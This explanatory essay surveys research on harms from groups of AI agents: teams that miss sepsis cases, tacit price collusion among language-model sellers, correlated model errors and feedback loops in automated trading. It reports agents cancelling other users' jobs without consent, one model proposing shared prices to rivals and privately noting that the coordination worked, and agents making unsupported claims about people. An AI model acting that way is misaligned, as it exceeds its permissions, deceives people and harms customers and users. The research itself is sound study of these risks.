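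Kosoy and Christiano would expect a capable agent to do this arithmetic and tell its owner, correctly, that an agreement is worth $100 a day. With meters on the pumps and a fine of more than $80 for running the extra hour, each agent does best by not running it. The difficulty is getting the farms to sign. Suppose six sign and four stay out. The four run the extra hour, so the signatories make $420 each and the outsiders make $520. Six is the smallest group for which signing beats having no agreement, since five signatories would make exactly $400 each. An aligned agent that expects six other farms to sign should therefore advise its owner to stay out. If all ten owners take that advice, there is no agreement and each makes $400.

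Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* for any case in which agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them and worse for none. They add that even capable agents may fail to reach a deal when they don't know how much the other side values it. A negotiator in this position has to weigh a larger demand against a greater risk of refusal, and sometimes both sides ask for too much. General improvements in AI may not remove this problem, because it comes from the incentive to hide information. Software might have options that people lack, such as disclosing a private fact only with a guarantee that the disclosure won't leave its owner worse off. Most work on such methods is still theoretical.

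Language models have done badly at managing shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 models managed fishing, grazing and industrial pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old. GovSim's agents could also respond to one another over time, unlike the farms' agents in the example. When others can respond to overuse by taking more themselves, restraint may be in an owner's own interest, so some of the collapses happened because agents served their owners badly, not because agents that served their owners well came into conflict.

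### Separate agents for rival users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested much newer models on problems of this kind. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and ran them with up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. In every scenario, several users want things they cannot all have. The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

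In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers asked for jobs to run overnight on a shared allowance of tokens, the units companies use to measure language model usage. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the allowance was only 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most. The table shows results for the two Claude models in teams that could exchange messages.

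| Setting | Score | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token allowance | Value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue of software changes before a release | Value of changes included, as % of the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Fully booked clinic | % of cases with the urgent patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

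In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the token allowance, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some jobs had to be cut. Personal assistants often failed because of timing. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but the message was in that agent's view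 at the time of ordering or booking in only 47–67%.

These results are weaker evidence for the farm example than the title suggests. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured the group's total score, which can fall even when some users gain. The coordinator also had all the information and full authority, so its advantage may have little to do with rival interests. The agents also did not always behave well. In more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude teams, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support, according to an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgement.

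The clinic results fit Kosoy and Christiano's view best. Agents for urgent patients often accepted a place on a waiting list or an appointment on a later day. The researchers then gave every agent a short set of instructions, chiefly to insist on a same-day visit. Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's result without those instructions. An agent that settles for the waiting list fails its own patient, so much of the clinic gap came from faults in single agents, although the team setting exposed them.

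The token allowance results fit Critch's view better. Here the researchers added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. The agents could follow a sensible plan once they had one, but they had not organised one themselves, as Kosoy would expect aligned systems to do, even though they could message one another all night. This is only weak evidence against her view, since nobody asked these agents to design a better arrangement and she had more capable systems in mind. But somebody has to appoint a lead, and Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces that develop without a plan may not have a lead.

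### Teams that belong to one owner

A company that runs nine agents can reorganise them whenever it likes, but rival owners cannot reorganise each other's agents. Hammond and colleagues use the term *miscoordination* for agents that share a goal and still fail to reach it. They expect it mostly where one owner deploys several agents on a joint task, but it can also happen between agents of different owners whose interests coincide. In the driving trials by Hammond and colleagues described earlier, two copies of GPT-3.5 had learned opposite conventions for letting an ambulance through. Both copies wanted the road clear and neither convention was wrong, so a message between them would have helped, but better alignment would not. The researchers expect advances in communication to solve many such problems, except where agents must act in a split second or cannot exchange enough information.

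Larger teams with one owner have failed in a less obvious way. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consulting proposal for a situation based on a real US federal enforcement case, and in the other two they wrote software. In one of the ten, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profit margins. That task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had raised its margins with discriminatory loans and later paid a $335 million settlement. The researchers scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

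With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business but much worse on ethics, where they scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal found the same pattern. Transcripts suggested two reasons. First, managers split the work into narrow pieces, so an agent asked only for financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. Second, agents that raised concerns by email got no answer, and the others then stopped writing to them.

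With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap (now on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in one of the software tasks. It stayed at 0.142 in the other software task, a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, took the two software tasks further. In one, a project manager and eight programmers, all AI agents running on the same model, build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. Of the 100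 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents have to decide how far to miss each target.

Single agents tended to overspend, while teams tended to miss patients with sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On the news recommender, which had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner could not have predicted these results from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's record on another task.

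To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real patient data, notice that it missed cases, and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers controlled statistically for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They call the pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychological studies of bystanders who fail to help because others are present. This explanation fits the news results less well. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help.

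Christiano might not accept any of this as harm from aligned agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Shen and colleagues' work among studies that, it concedes, never established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Nor did Srinivasan and colleagues, who take the single agent's behaviour as the aligned standard. If a programming agent notices missed patients but says nothing because the fault lies in another agent's module, Christiano would probably call it misaligned. Srinivasan and colleagues reply in effect that keeping to one's assignment can be sensible, since agents that exceed their instructions also cause harm. The missed patients cannot settle this disagreement. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that an investigator has to decide what counts as intended before looking at the outcome, because otherwise any harm can be classed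 as misalignment.

The experiments can test a more practical form of the objection, that improving single agents will make the group problem go away. The results for Opus 4.5 support it on two of the three kinds of task, but Mythos Preview's 59-point gap on the sepsis task is a strong reason not to rely on it. The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they share several researchers, the sepsis and news data, and a focus on Claude models. An owner could also have discovered these failures by testing the whole team before using it, which no single farm in the earlier example could do with its neighbours' agents.

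### When owners gain and customers pay

Automated pricing is a harder case for Kosoy and Christiano, because the agents' owners benefit. Hammond and colleagues define AI *collusion* as cooperation between AI systems where people want competition. When two sellers both keep prices high, they earn more and their customers pay more. A pricing agent that is better aligned, in the sense that it serves its owner better, may make this harm to customers worse.

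The agents need not exchange a word. In the standard model, two sellers set prices at the same time, see the results and repeat. The competitive price is the one at which neither could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a version in which both sellers start with a high price and return to the competitive price for good if either one undercuts. Let H be a seller's profit per round while both prices are high, U its profit in the round when it undercuts, and C its profit per round afterwards. Let δ be the value it places on a dollar earned in the next round, compared with a dollar now. Keeping the high price pays if

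H / (1 − δ) ≥ U + δC / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − C).

If H is $10, U is $15 and C is $6, the threshold is 5/9. A seller that values next round's dollar at more than about 56 cents does best by keeping its price high, provided its rival will retaliate. A similar threat could have protected the water in the farm example, but here it protects the sellers from competition.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that fairly simple programs can learn to behave this way. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Without being told to cooperate, pairs of programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut by charging low prices for several rounds, then gradually raising them again. Many economists doubted that the result mattered outside the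 laboratory, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received past prices and its own sales, but could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a computer program. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, and the finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, the sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

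Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue, which led to substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the agent's written reasoning alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its choices.

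Keppo and colleagues then examined how easily such pricing breaks down, using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
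| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |

Differences in patience, data or type of program weakened collusion, and so did adding a fourth and fifth seller. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Agents running on GPT-5-mini also responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, so an owner could use one to help prevent it, but would give up profit by doing so.

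How an owner sets up a pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible ways, and 25 pairings ended near the competitive price, some only after millions of rounds. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they saw a full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When the agents saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically set the probabilities that the system used to draw their prices, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

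Agents that can communicate with each other may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted privately that its "pricing coordination worked". This resembles an ordinary cartel and leaves messages that an investigator can read, whereas the experiments without communication leave almost no evidence except the prices.

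Outside simulations, the best evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. The software was an older kind of automation than language models. Hammond and colleagues report research by Assad and colleagues in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Stations chose whether to adopt, so other differences between them may explain part of the rise. But according to Keppo and colleagues, the same research found higher margins only where every local competitor had adopted such software, so an owner whose local rivals still set prices by hand would have seen no such rise.

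## How similar models make the same mistake at once

Pricing agents keep prices high by responding to what their rivals charge. AI systems can also cause harm together without responding to one another, if they are wrong in the same direction at the same time. This *correlated error* matters wherever many decisions combine into one result, as trades do in a market price.

### What a crowd can average away

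Suppose N trading agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ², and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² (each pair counts twice). Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average error is

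[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the crowd grows, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The second term does not contain N, so a larger crowd does not reduce it. This is the kind of floor that Nagaraj and Lee found.

A crowd of n independent agents would have an average error with variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

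n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.5, n is 1,000/500.5, or about two. The table assumes a σ of $10, so each agent's estimate is typically off by $10.

| Correlation ρ | Typical error, average of 10 agents | Typical error, average of 1,000 agents | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 | $0.32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | $3.30 | $1.05 | 91 |
| 0.1 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | $7.42 | $7.07 | 2.0 |
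| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two agents, means that averaging 1,000 agents reduces error only as much as averaging about 90 independent ones. The formula also leaves out any constant error common to all the agents. If every agent overvalues every share by $5, averaging their estimates doesn't remove the $5, and ρ doesn't reflect it, because correlation only measures how errors vary around their own average.

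### Seven models and one simulated share

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated ρ for language models and then let some of the models trade in a simulated market. To estimate ρ, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and fitted a line predicting its trades from the price gap. They then measured how closely the models matched one another in the behaviour that the gap did not explain.

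The correlation was higher between more capable models. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation among the 21 pairs when the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 48% when they used ratings from chatbot users. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the floor, ρσ², was 0.010. Dividing the floor by the variance gives a ρ of about 0.48, so even an unlimited number of such models would count as about two independent ones.

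Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those contain only three same-company pairs, so the result for providers is weaker than it sounds. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence on capability is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. The leftover behaviour is not necessarily error, since two good models that both react sensibly to an analyst's warning will make correlated trades.

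The panel also does not show that better models raise the floor. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could increase ρ while reducing σ², and that the floor rises only if the first effect is larger. They report one floor for the whole panel, not separate floors for weaker and stronger models.

In the market experiments, AI agents traded a single share alongside *noise traders*, which bought and sold at random. All the AI agents in a run used the same model. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The main measure was *tracking error*, the average distance between price and true value.

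When the agents had sound information, tracking error fell steadily as they replaced noise traders. In markets with only AI agents, it was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more heavily on a given price gap had lower error, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously. Agreement among the agents helped in this case because they all pushed the price towards the right value.

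Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's information in every round, all with the message that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on the lower figure. An agent that followed this advice would value a share really worth $120 at about $90, and so would sell at $100 when it should have bought. When all the traders were AI agents, tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market with only noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the commentary was vague and mixed instead, all three models' orders moved the price in the right direction every time.

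This experiment covers one share, with three runs per condition. Because the commentary told agents which estimate to use, it measures obedience to a false instruction more than any natural tendency to err together. A single agent would have made the same misjudgement alone. The effect on the price is collective, since one misled trader among 1,000 careful ones would barely move it. Ross and colleagues did not mix different models in one market, so they could not test whether variety would have helped.

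### The same model, similar training or the same input

Agents can share errors because they run on the same model, because different companies trained their models in similar ways, or because they all receive the same information. Buying models from several suppliers helps most with faults found in only one model. It reduces errors caused by similar training only to the extent that the suppliers train their models differently, and it cannot correct a false news report that reaches every model.

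An appendix by Ross and colleagues splits the variance of an agent's leftover behaviour into shares common to its model family, common to all agents and unique to that agent. Suppose these shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. Two agents then have a correlation of 0.5 if they are from the same family and 0.2 if they are not. A thousand agents in one family count as about two independent agents. They count as about 3.6 if spread evenly over four families, and about five if each belongs to a different family.

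These figures probably overstate the benefit of diversification, because the appendix assumes that whatever one family shares is independent of what the next family shares. If companies train on overlapping data and adjust their models towards similar human preferences, part of the 30% remains after switching suppliers. The 20% could also come from something other than news. In the simulated market, agents started with identical holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times.

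### How often different models share wrong answers

Tests outside finance give better evidence on similar training because they include many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

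More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for company and design. But unlike Ross and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company also agreed more on their mistakes, by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. They had tens of thousands of pairs, so they could detect an effect that would be easy to miss with 21. Using models from different suppliers therefore makes their mistakes somewhat more independent, but not much.

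*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under the effective-number formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs, by 0.047, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

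Lower correlation may not prevent many joint mistakes anyway. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, training simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another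 type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An owner who chooses a less accurate second model because it comes from a different family may end up with more undetected errors.

Systems can also all fail together more often than their average correlation suggests. Imagine three systems, each wrong half the time. The first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are independent, but all three fail together in a quarter of cases, twice the rate expected if the three were independent as a group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a rate of 5.2%. A standard statistical model using only the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is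 a small number, but the uncertainty range for the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted one, 1.7 to 3.4, excludes 1.

The format of a test changes such results considerably. Chen found that no question in a set of graduate-level science questions was missed by every model when answer options were given, but almost 13% were when the options were removed. With 67 models and a handful of options, some model will usually guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it would be in open-ended work.

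Other features of tests exaggerate shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one study failed the same 160 questions out of some 12,000, and in a few cases nearly all chose the same "wrong" answer because the question itself was flawed. Kim and colleagues use random guessing as their baseline, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people and models alike choose them more often. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of research on creative writing that compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. With a fairer comparison, much but not all of the apparent similarity disappeared. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models involved a river, but they had no matching collection from people, who may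 also favour river metaphors.

### When a better algorithm makes worse decisions

The theory of monoculture in automated decisions began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which proved that a more accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions when everyone adopts it, even if nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own ranking or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

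In a small example, three candidates are worth $200, $100 and $0 to a firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if the firm made the ranking and by 0.46 if the algorithm did. The algorithm therefore ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking. The expected value of each firm's hire is as follows:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
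|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | $124.1 | $122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127.7 | $123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm to rank candidates, whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, the harm is collective, because each ends up with $123.6 instead of the $124.1 it would get if neither did. With a shared list, the firm that chooses second gets the list's second choice, including any mistakes in the ranking. With a separate ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates again.

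The loss is also less than half a percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by an author of the original theorem, argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. It notes that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, so a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many do. It also cites research showing that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what the firms actually achieve. And a single algorithm could combine all the information that separate ones would have used, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture in such a hiring market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

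A guarantee against losing more than half of the possible value still allows large losses, though typical losses may be far smaller. More importantly, these results concern hiring, where one firm's bad choice doesn't make the remaining candidates any worse. They offer little reassurance about share markets, where a mistaken sale changes the price for everyone else.

### People herd too

Hedden and Raghavan also reply that people's errors are correlated too. Recruiters, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A fair test must compare AI systems with the people they would replace. In Kohli's sentence task, panels of people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. However, he estimated the figure for people by drawing from pooled answers as though the people were interchangeable. He also defined the correct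 answer as the majority view of 100 people, which favours human panels.

In trading, two Federal Reserve economists found the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, with language models in place of 32 finance professionals in London. A share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. *Herding* means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority. In one version, herding is never profitable. In the other, it sometimes is, because the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades. The table combines the original human results with averages over four models from Hansen and Lee (2026), an updated version of the study.

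| Share of decisions | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Herding never pays: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Herding never pays: herded | 4.9% | 0% |
| Herding sometimes pays: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Herding sometimes pays: herded | 6.2% | 0% |

The AI agents avoided herding partly because they reasoned poorly. They often valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what earlier trades revealed. As a result, they never herded in the 37% of decisions where herding was profitable. After the researchers told them when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions. An owner who wants profit may well give such instructions, so the zeros in the table describe only these models without guidance.

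The experiment also leaves out the main sources of correlation in Ross and colleagues' work. Each trader received a separate private signal, and Hansen and Lee state that monoculture is not their focus. Agents that reliably follow their own signals make a market more varied when those signals differ. If they all received the same false report, following it just as reliably would make them trade alike, even without copying one another.

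One variation did produce a mistake that only one model made. The researchers changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good, which accounted for a quarter of all decisions. The newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If traders had all chosen Claude 3.5 instead of being spread evenly across the four models, they would have made the mistake every time rather than a quarter of the time.

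## How automated selling deepens market falls

A mistaken sale affects more people than the trader who made it, because it lowers the price and other investors may follow rules to sell when the price falls. Such rules are common because they protect each investor from further losses. But when many investors follow them at once, their sales push the price down further. The best-known cases, from October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010, all predate modern AI and involved formulas, statistical models and fast but simple trading programs.

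### Once round the loop

Suppose a group of funds has $100 billion, all of it in shares, and wants its value to move by about 1% on a typical day. When measured volatility (the typical size of a daily move) rises above 1%, the funds shift money into cash in proportion. A widely used formula updates the measure each evening:

new volatility² = 0.94 × old volatility² + 0.06 × (the day's move)².

Volatility starts at 1%, and then bad news lowers prices by 4%. The formula gives 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.90, so measured volatility rises to √1.90, or 1.38%. The funds should now keep only 1/1.38 of their money in shares, or about 73%. They sell about $26 billion of their remaining $96 billion in shares, and their selling lowers prices again.

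Measured volatility rises a second time only if this new fall is bigger than 1.38%. If the sales lower prices by 1%, the measure slips to 1.36% and the funds stop selling. If they lower prices by 3%, the measure rises to 1.53% and the funds sell about $6 billion more. But in a market where $26 billion of sales moves prices by 3%, another $6 billion moves them by only about 0.7%, which is too little to raise the measure again, so the funds stop selling.

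Rules that respond to losses can keep triggering sales for longer. Suppose the funds have promised never to let their $100 billion drop below $80 billion, and hold three times the $20 billion cushion in shares, or $60 billion. A 1% fall in share prices costs them $0.6 billion and shrinks the cushion to $19.4 billion, so they should now hold $58.2 billion in shares. They still have $59.4 billion, so they sell $1.2 billion. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, these sales lower prices by a further 0.6%, which triggers more sales and another fall of 0.36%, and so on.

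The *loop gain*, κ, is the further fall that each 1% fall produces, here 0.6. As long as κ is below 1, the rounds shrink and an initial fall of x adds up to

x + κx + κ²x + … = x / (1 − κ).

If κ is above 1, each round of selling is bigger than the last. The rule is the same throughout the table, and only the amount of money managed under it changes.

| Money following the rule | Sales after a 1% fall | Loop gain κ | Total fall |
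|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| $100 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| $150 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.9 | 10% |
| $200 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.2 | Grows each round |

Independent researcher Saurabh Kohli derives the same condition in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), along with the share of the market at which κ reaches 1. No single fund could find that point by studying its own rule, because it depends on how much money other funds manage in the same way. It also depends on buyers. If they buy less during a panic, so that $1 billion of sales moves prices by 0.9% instead of 0.5%, κ for the $100 billion group rises from 0.6 to 1.08. In practice, the rounds of selling can't grow forever, because the funds have fewer shares to sell each time and bargain hunters eventually arrive.

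### 1987 and 2007

The loss-based rule in the example is a form of *portfolio insurance*, which was popular with American pension funds in the 1980s. By October 1987, according to Kohli, investors were managing $60–90 billion with such formulas, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling the formulas called for. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October. It is uncertain how much of this fall the formulas caused, because prices also fell steeply that month in countries where few investors used them.

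In August 2007, funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily over a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that the funds held similar positions, so when some of them sold in a hurry, the others lost money and sold too. The funds had bought some shares and bet against others. Unwinding both kinds of position pushed some prices down and others up, so the market as a whole moved much less than the funds' losses would suggest. Because the funds did not publish their trades, Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode by simulating a typical strategy.

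### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a joint report in September 2010, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the flash crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

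High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold few contracts, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then began selling. With few other buyers, they traded the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their net holding. The selling program used volume to measure how busy the market was, so it sold faster. Its target was 9% of volume, so every 27,000 contracts that the fast traders passed around allowed it to sell about 2,400 more.

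The feedback loop therefore ran through trading volume, whereas with portfolio insurance it had run through price. Between 2:41 pm and 2:45 pm the E-mini fell by more than 5%. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, and many firms' systems had stopped trading them. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The main indexes closed about 3% down.

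CME, which ran the E-mini market, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were recovering. This is a fair objection to the idea that the order was simply too big, but a weaker answer to the regulators, who attributed the trouble to the speed of the sales and the shortage of buyers.

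The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. On this evidence, they did not start the crash, but their usual practice of holding very small positions for very short periods made them poor buyers in an emergency.

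In 2015 US prosecutors named a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders probably did not cause the collapse, though they may have made the market more fragile that afternoon.

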